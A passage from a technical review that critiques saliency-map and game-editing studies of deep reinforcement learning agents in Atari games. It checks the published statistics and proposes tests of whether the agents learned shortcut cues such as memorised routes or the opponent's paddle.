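An agent could plausibly use the score to follow a memorised route. The enemies follow the same loops in every game, so a route that avoids them once will avoid them again if the player keeps to the same timing. The score rises as the player completes new stretches of passage, so it shows roughly how far along the route the player is. The score and the player's position together would usually be enough to pick the next turn. But the filled-in passages show the same thing, so an agent could also follow a memorised route without using the score.

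### Overwriting the score

Atrey and colleagues overwrote the score in four ways.

| Edit | What happens to the score | How the display behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Goes to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | Keeps dropping back to zero |
| Random values | Becomes a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | Jumps up and down |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | Never changes |
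| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and loses 1 to 20 points at every step | Counts down |

If the amount subtracted in the last edit averages about 10 points, the display reaches zero after roughly 290 steps.

They recorded the accumulated reward and the saliency of the score display over the first 1,000 steps of a game, averaging over 50 samples. They measured this saliency as the mean in a box of 25 by 15 pixels around the score. If the agent died before step 1,000, they kept its reward at the last value and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

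All four edits changed the accumulated reward, by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out two edits as harming performance, the resets and the random values, whose numbers follow no order. Yet under every edit, the saliency of the display changed over time in nearly the same way as in unedited games. The researchers conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that the same saliency can accompany quite different play.

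The score display evidently affects how this agent plays, but it is less clear that the agent uses it as a guide. If the agent looked up its moves by score, a display stuck at 120 or counting down from 3,000 should harm its play about as much as random numbers would. The paper's wording suggests that the fixed and decreasing scores did less harm, which doesn't fit a simple lookup table.

The hypothesis also predicts that the agent follows similar paths, but reward measures this poorly. An agent could earn the same reward on two different routes, or die on its usual route after falling a few steps behind schedule. An experimenter could record how long the player stays on its usual path after each edit. If the agent uses the score to choose its turns, it should start taking wrong turns soon after the display starts showing a false score.

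Alternatively, any unfamiliar change might have disrupted the agent's play. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained DQN agents on Intervenidar, an editable version of Amidar. In one example, they started a trained agent in a game with one segment of passage already filled in. The agent had less to do, but it earned only about a tenth as much reward as from the normal start. In tests with one to four segments filled in, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment.

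If Atrey and colleagues' agent is similarly fragile, a strange number on the screen could make it pause long enough to run into an enemy. An experimenter could check for this by making an equally large change to a part of the screen that carries no information about progress. If the agent survives that change but dies when the score is false, the score itself affects its play.

### Whether the edits also changed the reward

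In Atari games the reward is the change in score, so overwriting the score could also corrupt the reward. Witty and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 1 whenever the score rose from one step to the next, and 0 otherwise. Atrey and colleagues used a different simulator, Toybox, and don't explain how they calculated the reward in the edited games. Toybox's documentation describes its Python layer as an imitation of ALE, the standard Atari software, so their reward may well have come from the stored score too.

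Under the rule Witty and colleagues used, the errors could be large. The random edit replaces the score about 80 times in 1,000 steps, and roughly half of those replacements raise it. That would add about 40 false rewards on a board with only 88 segments to fill. The fixed edit could hide every point the agent earned if the game restored the old score before calculating the reward.

Such errors would affect the measurement but not the play, because the trained agent no longer learns from reward. They also can't kill the player, so the early deaths are good evidence that the edits changed what the agent did. But the errors would make comparisons between edits doubtful. An experimenter could avoid this problem by counting filled segments and steps survived, which don't depend on the score.

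### How closely saliency and reward changed together

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether reward and saliency departed from normal at the same time. For each edit, they correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency using Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. The p-values in brackets are the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were really none. Jacobian values are available for three of the four edits.

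| Edit | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 (p < 0.001) | −0.10 (p = 0.002) | – |
| Random values | 0.142 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.49) | 0.281 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed | 0.041 (p = 0.20) | −0.02 (p = 0.44) | 0.286 (p < 0.001) |
| Decremented | 0.119 (p < 0.001) | −0.09 (p = 0.007) | 0.261 (p < 0.001) |

The paper's text contradicts these numbers. When discussing object saliency, Atrey and colleagues write that the p-values were insignificant "for all but one intervention". In their table, only the fixed score has a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the other interventions were significant.

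The error doesn't change the paper's main point, because even the strongest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The p-values are also much too low. They match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent data points, but neighbouring steps in a game are far from independent.

Some of the positive correlations may come from how Atrey and colleagues handled deaths. Once an edited game ends, its reward stops growing and its saliency is zero, while the unedited games continue. As more edited games end, the differences in reward and saliency between edited and unedited games grow together, even if the display was equally salient in every game while the agent was alive. Averaging saliency only over games still in progress would remove this effect.

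A low correlation is also weaker evidence against the maps than it may seem, because an agent can rely heavily on the score without the saliency of the score display changing whenever the score does. If an agent relies heavily on the score, the display should be salient and the agent should play badly when the score is false, and both happened here.

Object saliency measures the effect of removing the score digits, while the edits replace them with other digits. Suppose the network's logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0 when the display shows 150, and 1, 2 and 0 when an edit changes it to 40. If painting over the digits turns all three logits to 0 in both cases, half the sum of the squared changes is 2.5 each time. The display therefore gets the same saliency score in both cases, even though the edit switches the agent's preferred action from the first to the second.

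The map therefore suggested that the display matters, but it couldn't show how the agent used the number. To find out, an experimenter could change only the digits in a few hundred saved observations and compare the action probabilities. This would also separate the direct effect of the score from the effects of the player leaving its usual path.

### Distance to the enemies in ordinary play

While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies close to the player tended to be more salient. This led to their third hypothesis:

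{enemy} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to recognise when an enemy is near}, resulting in {keeping out of its way}

They first checked the impression without editing anything. In 1,000 frames from one game, they recorded each enemy's Manhattan distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical distance) and the mean saliency in a 7-by-7-pixel box around the enemy. If nearby enemies are more salient, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

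| Enemy | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 (p = 0.26) | −0.204 (p < 0.001) | −0.055 (p = 0.08) |
| 2 | −0.298 (p = 0.35) | −0.191 (p < 0.001) | −0.145 (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 0.119 (p < 0.001) | −0.283 (p < 0.001) | −0.113 (p < 0.001) |
| 4 | −0.275 (p < 0.001) | −0.320 (p < 0.001) | −0.087 (p = 0.006) |
| 5 | 0.047 (p = 0.13) | −0.217 (p < 0.001) | −0.076 (p = 0.02) |

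The object saliency entry for enemy 2 must be wrong. The table gives a correlation of −0.298 and a p-value of 0.35, but with 1,000 frames that correlation would have a p-value far below 0.001. A correlation of −0.0298 would give almost exactly 0.35, so the table is probably missing a zero after the decimal point. The other object saliency entries are consistent with 1,000 frames.

Atrey and colleagues write that object saliency clearly has no correlation with distance. That is fair for enemies 1, 2 and 5, if the correction is right. But enemy 4 was more salient when it was closer, as they had expected, and enemy 3 was slightly more salient when it was further away, so there is no consistent pattern across the five enemies.

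In the perturbation maps, all five enemies tended to be more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. The link is weak, since distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation, but it is consistent across enemies, so the paper's statement that the other two methods gave no correlation is too strong. The Jacobian correlations are weaker still, though they all have the same sign.

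The width of the blur might still explain the link. The player is almost always salient, and the blur is wide enough that some of the player's saliency can spill into the box of an adjacent enemy, even if the enemy has no effect on the network's output. An experimenter could check this by measuring saliency in boxes placed on empty stretches of passage at various distances from the player. If it also rises near the player, the blur is at least part of the cause.

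This analysis could also be mostly missing a real effect. An enemy may matter only when it is very close, and a correlation over all distances dilutes such an effect. Suppose an enemy's distance varies evenly between 0 and 200 pixels, and its saliency doubles when it comes within 10 pixels. If saliency also varies randomly by about half its usual value, the correlation is only about −0.15.

Manhattan distance also ignores the layout of the maze. An enemy in the next passage can be 10 pixels away but need many steps to reach the player, while a more distant one could be about to block the only way out. The number of steps before the enemy could catch the player would be a better measure of danger.

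### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues then edited the game. At each step, they moved the currently salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured their saliency again. The enemies teleport back to their fixed loops, but this matters less here than in a rollout because each saliency map needs only one observation.

The next table gives the resulting correlations. The sample sizes are not in the paper. They are a new calculation from its published r and p values, using the standard formula

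t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the sample size and t is the test statistic that determines p. For enemy 5, a p-value of 0.47 corresponds to a t of about 0.72. With r = −0.063, n comes out at about 133. Rounding in the published values makes these estimates uncertain by at least 10%.

| Enemy | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Estimated sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 (p = 0.97) | −0.126 (p = 0.01) | 410 |
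| 2 | 0.039 (p = 0.68) | 0.132 (p = 0.16) | 110 |
| 3 | −0.022 (p = 0.79) | −0.008 (p = 0.92) | 150 |
| 4 | −0.028 (p = 0.75) | 0.003 (p = 0.98) | 130 |
| 5 | −0.063 (p = 0.47) | 0.032 (p = 0.71) | 130 |

The estimate for enemy 1 comes from its perturbation result because its object result is too close to zero to be informative. This estimate is consistent with Atrey and colleagues' remark that enemy 1 had a larger sample because it was salient more often.

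This table omits the Jacobian results because the paper lists zero for every slope, correlation and p-value. These values can't all be right, since a correlation of exactly zero has a p-value of 1. Atrey and colleagues conclude from the zeros that distance has no effect on Jacobian saliency. A failed calculation seems at least as likely, because moving an enemy would normally change the network's derivatives at least slightly.

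For object saliency, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero. For perturbation saliency, the link found in ordinary play mostly disappears, except for enemy 1, which has the largest sample and was somewhat more salient when it was closer. This could be chance, since ten independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower about one time in ten.

With samples of 110 to 150, an observed correlation has to be stronger than about 0.16 to 0.18 to be significant at the 0.05 level. A true correlation has to be about 0.23 to 0.26 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so correlations of 0.1 or 0.15 would usually go undetected.

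The slopes suggest the test was even less sensitive than this. A slope is the average change in saliency for each additional unit of distance. The ± values are 95% margins of error, again calculated from the published values rather than given in the paper.

| Enemy | Object, ordinary play | Object, enemy moved | Perturbation, ordinary play | Perturbation, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.052 | −0.374 ± 0.3 |
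| 2 | −0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.06 | −0.043 | 0.536 ± 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.008 ± 0.06 | −0.065 | −0.039 ± 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.011 ± 0.07 | −0.103 | −0.005 ± 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.033 ± 0.09 | −0.062 | −0.083 ± 0.4 |

Enemy 4 had the clearest link between distance and object saliency in ordinary play, with a slope of −0.008. After the move, its slope was slightly steeper, at −0.011, but the margin of error is so wide that the true slope could be zero or several times as steep as in ordinary play. If the paper uses the same units throughout, a slope of −0.008 in the edited data would correspond to a correlation of about −0.02. Reliably detecting a correlation that weak would take nearly 20,000 samples, and the test had about 130.

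The difference arises because, relative to distance, saliency varied more than ten times as much in the edited data as in ordinary play. Perhaps the edits moved the enemies only a short way, or saliency varied more in the frames that Atrey and colleagues chose. In either case, they were too quick to describe the effect as close to zero. A slope can look tiny just because of the units, and their margins of error are much larger than the slopes they needed to detect.

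The perturbation results contain another error. For enemies 4 and 5, the slope is negative but the correlation is positive, although the two must have the same sign. Both effects are small, so it matters little which sign is correct.

A better version of the test would take a few thousand frames, picked without regard to saliency, and move each enemy to a set of distances from the player chosen in advance, including right next to the player. If frames are picked because an enemy is already salient, part of that saliency may be due to chance, and it would then tend to fall after any move, whether towards the player or away.

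Even a sensitive test of this kind couldn't establish whether the agent avoids enemies, because that requires letting it play. An agent could stay well away from enemies even if a distant one at the next junction was more salient than a close one in another passage. The network could also respond strongly to nearby enemies even if the agent had never learned to escape them.

### Enemies that move in new ways

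Tosch and colleagues had already done this with an A2C agent trained in Toybox. They let the agent play against enemies that followed four different rules:

- a lookup table, which sends the enemies round the same loops as in training;
- "Amidar movement", in which an enemy keeps travelling diagonally across the grid and reverses its vertical or horizontal direction at the edges;
- random movement, in which an enemy picks a direction at every junction;
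- pursuit, in which an enemy turns at random until the player comes into its line of sight and then heads for the player.

An agent that watches the enemies should cope reasonably well with all of these, although being chased is harder for any player. One that has memorised a route between the enemies' usual loops should struggle once the enemies leave those loops.

At first the agent did fine under every rule, but this shows very little about whether it avoids enemies. The enemies start far from the player, so the agent could fill in passages for a while however they moved. As the game went on, the enemies closed in and the agent had fewer chances to earn points.

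Tosch and colleagues then made the test harder by starting the enemies close to the player. To their surprise, the agent still did well. They looked at the games and found that it pressed the jump button at the beginning, which lets the player get past enemies.

They therefore repeated both tests with jumping disabled. From the normal start, the agent did about as well as before, so it hadn't depended on jumping there. With the enemies nearby, it died quickly under all three unfamiliar rules. The exception was the lookup table, under which the enemies would have returned to their usual loops almost immediately. Tosch and colleagues conclude that the agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies "so much as memorize their observed paths".

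The agent may have jumped to avoid nearby enemies, or it may start every game by jumping, which would also have let it survive. A comparison of how often it jumps in the first few seconds when enemies are nearby and when they are far away would show which. If the rates are the same, the agent escaped by habit.

The agent's quick deaths when it can't jump suggest that it is bad at avoiding enemies, but they also need a comparison, because a player surrounded by several enemies may have no way out. An experimenter could have a program search ahead for the safest moves from the same starting positions. If that program usually survives and the agent usually dies, the agent is bad at avoiding enemies. An easier test would place one enemy near the player, with an open passage on the other side, and record which way the agent turns.

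This agent and the one that Atrey and colleagues studied are a closer match than the agents in the Breakout tests. Both are A2C agents trained on Amidar with the same software package, one for 50 million steps and the other for 40 million. But they are separate agents, only one was tested with nearby enemies, and nobody has measured both saliency and avoidance in the same agent.

### Missing enemies and enemies out of step

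Witty and colleagues also edited the enemies when they tested DQN agents. In some games they removed one to four enemies at random before the start. In others they shifted one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path, so it followed its usual loop but its timing relative to the other enemies changed.

Removing enemies makes the game safer, so an agent that simply steers away from any enemy it meets should survive at least as long as in a normal game. But in the sample games that Witty and colleagues plotted, those from all the edited starts were consistently shorter than the normal ones. This fits an agent that depends on the usual arrangement of enemies, although each plot covers just one game.

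They also trained new agents on the edited games to see what reward was possible. An agent trained with a shifted enemy reached 74% of the original agent's reward in normal games. One trained with enemies missing reached only 14%, which is odd because the game should be safer without them. Training may have gone badly, so this result is a poor guide to how well an agent should do when enemies are missing.

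Other agents took 50 random actions at the start of every training game. This breaks up the fixed timing between the player and the enemies, so a memorised route no longer works every time. These agents scored almost twice as much as the original agent in the edited games. When an enemy was shifted, their scores were close to those of the agent trained on exactly that change.

So how well an agent copes with a displaced enemy depends heavily on how varied its training was. This suggests a more direct test of the saliency maps. An experimenter could train ten agents from the usual fixed start and ten with random opening moves, confirm that the second group copes better with a displaced enemy, and then compare the saliency of nearby enemies in the two groups. If saliency is no higher in the second group, then high saliency on an enemy is weak evidence that an agent is watching for it.

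## Pong and simplified games: the right object highlighted for the wrong reason

Researchers have made saliency maps of trained Pong agents and also tested how those agents play when the highlighted opponent changes. Nobody has done both for Amidar's enemies. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for trained PPO and DQN agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play, since a good player has to meet the ball and send it past the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, however, the agents could no longer return the ball. The researchers concluded that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

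In Atrey and colleagues' template, the obvious explanation of the maps is:

{ball and both paddles} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {where the ball is going and where the opponent is}, resulting in {returning the ball out of the opponent's reach}

The explanation that Delfosse and colleagues arrived at has the same beginning:

{ball and both paddles} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {the height of the opponent's paddle}, resulting in {keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's}

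The opponent's paddle matters whether the agent uses it to decide where to aim or where to stand, so it should be bright on the saliency map in either case. The map therefore cannot show which way the agent uses the paddle.

### Finding the cue in an agent whose rules can be read

The researchers did not get the idea from the maps. They got it from a different kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot (short for "successive concept bottleneck agent") and which they built so that people could follow its decisions. A SCoBot works in three stages:

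1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects, each with its current and previous position, its size and its colour.
2. A set of fixed formulas turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, selects the action.

Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose actions from the relations, then built the tree to imitate the network's choices. In the skiing game, for example, the tree steers right in one situation because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away. Across nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than ordinary agents that learn from pixels.

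In Pong, the tree's choice of action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This odd result makes sense because the opponent's paddle is programmed to constantly follow the ball's height, with a small delay. The correlation between the two heights is above 0.99.

This makes the opponent's paddle an excellent substitute for the ball. Suppose the ball rises by 2 pixels per step and the opponent lags two steps behind. An agent that stays level with the opponent is then only 4 pixels too low. Its own paddle is much taller than that, so it still returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle more dependable than the ball.

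The tree is direct evidence only about the SCoBot. It shows that an agent can learn this rule through training and play Pong well with it. The pixel-based agents might have learned something else, so they needed a separate test.

### Hiding the opponent

In a variation called NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The ball is still visible and behaves normally, so an agent that tracks the ball has the information it needs to return it, although it can't see the opponent when choosing where to aim.

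Delfosse and colleagues used this game to test agents they had trained on ordinary Pong. The scores of both the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. Several DQN agents did about as badly.

The researchers then trained new SCoBots after deleting the opponent from the list of objects. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy, which shows that a player can do well without seeing the opponent. They did so by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. The result also strengthens the explanation for the earlier SCoBots' collapse, because agents without access to the suspected cue did not collapse.

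Delfosse and colleagues write that the result calls the faithfulness of saliency maps into question. That seems too strong for these maps, because they marked the opponent's paddle as important and hiding it ruined the agents' play. The mistake was to assume the paddle mattered to the agents for the same reason it would matter to a person.

### Freezing the opponent

NoEnemy removes an object that was on the screen throughout training, so the missing paddle might have confused the agents for some other reason. Another variation, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible but makes it a misleading cue. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball back.

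In the 2024 *HackAtari* paper, Delfosse and colleagues do this by editing the game's memory. While the ball moves toward the agent, the software resets the opponent's paddle at every step to the height it had when it hit the ball. Once the ball heads back, the resets stop and the opponent chases it as usual.

The edit therefore makes the cue wrong when the agent needs it. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 60 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 110. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle would also have moved to about 110 by then. In LazyEnemy it is still at 60, so an agent that copies it waits there and misses. Copying still works if the ball flies almost level.

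A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 there and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, roughly a 21–5 win and a 21–8 loss. Random play averaged −20.1 in LazyEnemy, so the agents lost about four fifths of their lead over random play. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the edited game was at least as winnable as the original.

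The agents still did somewhat better than random. An agent that copies the opponent's paddle and returns only the flatter shots could do this, but so could one that uses the ball to some extent. The scores can't distinguish the two because they don't include where the agent's paddle was when it missed.

### Other simplified games

The *HackAtari* paper reports the same comparison for other games. The table shows average scores for PPO agents trained on the usual game, PPO agents trained on the edited game, and people. The researchers trained three agents per condition and, for each game, tested at least three people who had practised on the usual version.

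| Game and edit | PPO, usual game | PPO, edited game | PPO trained on edited game | People, usual game | People, edited game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
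| Boxing, only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The agents did worse in every edited game, while people did better in all of them except Boxing, where losing an arm is a handicap. In most cases, agents trained on the edited game did about as well as, or better than, the original agents did on the unedited game.

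Donkey Kong and Kangaroo are exceptions because agents trained on the edited versions also scored zero, so we can infer little from the original agents' zeros about what they had learned to recognise. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level because they had never been rewarded for it in training. In ordinary Kangaroo, an agent can score highly by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. The edited version has no monkeys, so the agent can't score that way. The test does show that the agent was not on its way to rescue the young kangaroo, the aim of the game, but a recording of ordinary play would show that too.

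A higher human score is weak evidence that an edit made a game easier. In Freeway, people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when the cars were painted black, which shouldn't make the road easier to cross. Practice could explain the rise, or chance, since there were so few players. In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, with similar averages of −13.7 and −12.2. The agents' scores collapsed after the edit, but only to about the human level.

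### The larger study of 2025

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, May 2025) made a larger comparison. It took agents trained with several algorithms and tested them on simplified versions of their Atari games. Agents trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, lost more than half of their performance on 10 of 15 games. The researchers concluded that agents, unlike people, perform much worse on easier versions of the games they trained on.

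The preprint gives inconsistent numbers of participants and variations. An appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and that 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text also gives the number as 134. The preprint mentions both 30 and 32 variations, and its full list has 32. The public record shows only the version that Delfosse and colleagues submitted on 27 May 2025, so no revision has resolved these discrepancies. A difference of six participants or two variations would hardly change the main result.

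Even so, this study's evidence on human players is much stronger than the 2024 paper's, which came from a handful of players per game. Percentage drops in Atari scores are harder to interpret, because they depend on which score counts as zero. In LazyEnemy, the agents' score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, a drop equal to 179% of the original score but 79% of their lead over random play.

Several of the edits are very small. In Space Invaders, two variations move the shields by 1 or 3 pixels. In the shrunken picture the agent receives, a 1-pixel sideways shift is only about half a pixel. A person would hardly notice, and the shields protect the ship as well as before.

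This makes the shift useful to compare with removing the shields, which cut PPO agents' scores by about a third in the 2024 tests while people's average rose slightly, from 640 to 726. Removing the shields takes away shelter as well as changing the picture, while shifting them mostly just changes the picture. If an agent's score falls about as far after the shift as after the removal, the loss of shelter probably didn't cause the drop. If the score falls only after the removal, the agent may have depended on the shields for protection, or it may tolerate a small change in the picture but not a large one.

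In Freeway, where the player scores by crossing a busy road, another variation stops all the cars but leaves them visible, so any player can cross safely. On the study's project page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) list crossing this road among the simple tasks that agents fail.

The agents may have learned to avoid cars, even though this result suggests otherwise. An agent could have learned to wait whenever a car is close to its path, which works in ordinary Freeway because the car soon drives on. A stationary car could make the same agent wait forever. The agent would be responding to the right object for the right reason, and would fail only because its rule assumes that cars move. To check this, an experimenter could park the cars at various distances from the player's path. An agent that waits for gaps should cross when the cars are far away and stop when one is near, while an agent that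 moves in a memorised rhythm should do much the same in both cases.

### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

All of these tests face the same objection. A neural network can behave unpredictably on any input that differs from its training data, so a lower score may show only that the agent adapts badly to new inputs, not that it relied on a shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues reply that they made the games easier. Earlier robustness tests mostly made games harder, and people struggle with harder games too, so a drop in performance there is ambiguous. An easier game requires no skill that the original didn't, so an agent that had learned the original game's skills should do at least as well in it. If the agent does much worse, what it learned must have worked only under the original conditions.

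This is a good argument about what the agent can do in general, and it rules out the possibility that the new game was too difficult. As a further check, agents trained on the edited game LazyEnemy averaged 18.1. The same algorithm can therefore master that game, so the original agents' fall to −12.6 reflects what they had learned.

It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because an easier game can also be an unfamiliar one. In Freeway, the colour of a car has no bearing on when to cross, but the agents still lost about a fifth of their score with black cars. They may have used colour as a cue, for instance to tell a fast lane from a slow one. Or they may have been watching the cars' positions, as they should, but failed to detect black cars reliably, which would be a fault in perception rather than a shortcut.

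We also can't assume that novelty always harms an agent's play equally. Beylier and colleagues tested PPO agents that kept playing Breakout well when every brick changed colour, and Foley and colleagues' agents coped with many unfamiliar launch angles. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of novelty in the same agent and game.

The argument from simplification is weakest when the claim concerns a single named feature. It compares the difficulty of two games, which doesn't show which feature caused the drop in performance. If an agent fails in an easier game, it may be reasonable to conclude that it has learned a shortcut, but identifying that shortcut as the opponent's paddle requires separate evidence.

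Pong has more of that evidence than the other games:

- Both edits target the opponent's paddle, one by removing the cue and the other by making it misleading, and both do severe damage.
- LazyEnemy uses only familiar objects. Just their relative positions are new, so a strange-looking screen is a less likely cause of the drop than it is in NoEnemy.
- The opponent's program explains why the cue works in training.
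- In the SCoBots, the rule is visible in the decision tree, and agents without access to the opponent's position cope with NoEnemy.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the pixel-based agents depended on the opponent's paddle. The best available explanation is that they used it as a stand-in for the ball's height, but this remains an inference for these agents because the most direct evidence for that rule comes from the SCoBots. The pixel-based agents' maps also highlighted the ball, so these agents may have combined the two cues.

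An experimenter could test the inference by measuring the agent's movements instead of its score. While the ball is traveling toward the agent, the software could hold the opponent's paddle 20 pixels above where it would normally be, without changing the ball. An agent that copies the paddle should end up about 20 pixels too high. One that combines the cues should also end up consistently too high, but by less. If the altered paddle merely disrupts the network, the errors should have no consistent direction.

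To control for novelty, the experimenter could hide the opponent only while the ball is moving away from the agent. The screen would look as strange as in NoEnemy, but the agent wouldn't yet need to know where the ball will arrive. If the agent keeps returning the ball, then hiding the opponent's paddle hurts its play only when it needs the paddle as a cue.

### Agents that receive objects

The 2025 study also tested SCoBots, which did better than the pixel-based agents. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. The IMPALA figure counts games with a loss above 50%, so the two aren't directly comparable, but IMPALA lost less than 30% on at most five games.

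One likely reason is that a list of objects leaves out many changes in appearance. If a car turns black, its position and speed in the list stay the same, and the agent is affected only if it also uses the colour. Object-based agents can therefore also serve as a rough control for the objection that agents fail because the edited screen looks unfamiliar. If a pixel-based agent fails after an edit and an object-based agent doesn't, the unfamiliar look is a plausible cause. If both fail, the cause is more likely to be the rule they have learned. However, the two kinds of agent learn separately, so one may have learned a shortcut that the other didn't.

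Both failed in Pong, which also shows that a list of objects doesn't prevent shortcuts. The opponent's height correlates with the ball's height in the list just as it does on the screen. The SCoBots improved only after a person noticed the problem and deleted the opponent. That person had to know which object to delete, and in a game where the opponent matters for aiming, the deletion could also have deprived the agent of useful information.

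### The follow-up in 2026

The same group repeated this kind of test in JAXtari, its rewritten set of Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, with three training runs for each, then tested them on modified versions without further training. They compared the scores before and after each modification to each game, and summarised the changes with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate.

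Most changes were for the worse, and improvements were rare. The researchers describe this as extending the 2025 result to a wider range of modifications. They also report that agents trained in JAXtari found the same shortcuts as agents trained on the original games, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. This eases the worry that agents might learn to play rewritten games differently.

The wider range also makes the average harder to interpret, because some modifications change the goal, for example by turning a bonus into a penalty. A trained agent gets no signal that the reward has changed, so it will keep collecting the former bonus and lose points. A person who hadn't been told would do the same at first. This drop in score isn't evidence that the agent learned a shortcut, but a drop in a simplified game with the same goal may be.

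Delfosse and colleagues take the size of the change as a sign of whether an agent has learned the causal structure of the task or "brittle heuristics". An agent can also fall between the two, like the hypothetical Freeway agent that waits for cars to pass. JAXtari is well suited to telling these cases apart. For Pong, researchers could run the displaced-paddle test on a few dozen separately trained agents and make saliency maps for each. If agents that copy the opponent and agents that follow the ball have similar maps, even a careful reader could not detect the shortcut from the maps.

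## What a changed or unchanged response proves

To get from an edited game to a conclusion about what an agent has learned, one needs assumptions about the network, the map and the edit. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall in Breakout, they expected the highlight to follow the tunnel. Their argument runs:

1. Training is over, so the network's weights no longer change.
2. With fixed weights, the link between the network's representation of a concept and the saliency of that concept survives any edit that keeps the concept.
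3. Mirroring the wall keeps the concept, because a tunnel on the right is still a tunnel.
4. So if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should be as salient on the right as on the left.

### Fixed weights and uneven saliency

Mirroring the wall together with the ball and paddle keeps everything about the tunnel that should matter to a player. The network's weights are also fixed, but it is doubtful that this fixes the link between representation and saliency. Fixed weights guarantee only that the same picture always produces the same output. Tunnels in different places make different pictures, and the network can respond to one more strongly than to another.

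Suppose a network recognises every tunnel and raises the logit for moving towards it, by 4 if the tunnel is on the left and by 2 if it is on the right. All the other logits are 0. An agent that plays its most probable action moves towards the tunnel in both cases. But if a blur hides the tunnel completely, the perturbation score is ½ × 4² = 8 on the left and ½ × 2² = 2 on the right, so the left tunnel is four times as bright on the saliency map.

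Atrey and colleagues also write that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when the game changes, which describes an ideal player. Training rewards a network for performing well in the situations it encounters, and the researchers are trying to find out whether it performs equally well in others.

### When the highlight doesn't follow the object

If the highlight fades when the tunnel moves, something in the argument is false, but the map can't show what. The agent may have no general concept of a tunnel, or it may have one that the map registers unevenly. The edit may also have changed something besides the tunnel's position.

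A test without saliency maps can show whether the agent lacks the concept or the map fails to show it. An experimenter can take a few hundred saved states with an open tunnel on the left, mirror each one, copy all of these states with the tunnel bricked up, and let the agent play a few shots from every version. For example, 60% of shots might go to the left tunnel when it is open, and 30% to the same columns when bricks fill them. If the figures on the right are 58% and 30%, the agent responds to tunnels on both sides and the map is misleading. If they are 31% and 30%, the agent responds only to tunnels on the left, and the map correctly differed between the two sides.

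A change in the map may have causes other than the edit. Comparing maps from neighbouring unedited frames helps to check for this, as does making maps with other types of disturbance, since Huber and colleagues found that the type of disturbance matters a great deal.

A highlight that does follow the tunnel isn't proof either. Atrey and colleagues say only that it would be "stronger evidence" for the representation, which is about right, because a network that responds to any notch in the wall would produce the same result. One could test for this by adding a notch with a brick left at the top, so that the ball can't get through, and checking whether it is just as salient.

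### Two cues that agree in training

An unchanged response takes as much care to interpret as a changed one. A hypothetical Pong agent receives only two numbers, the ball's height b and the opponent's height e, and moves up when its output is above 5. In training, both heights are 10. Masking an object sets its height to 0.

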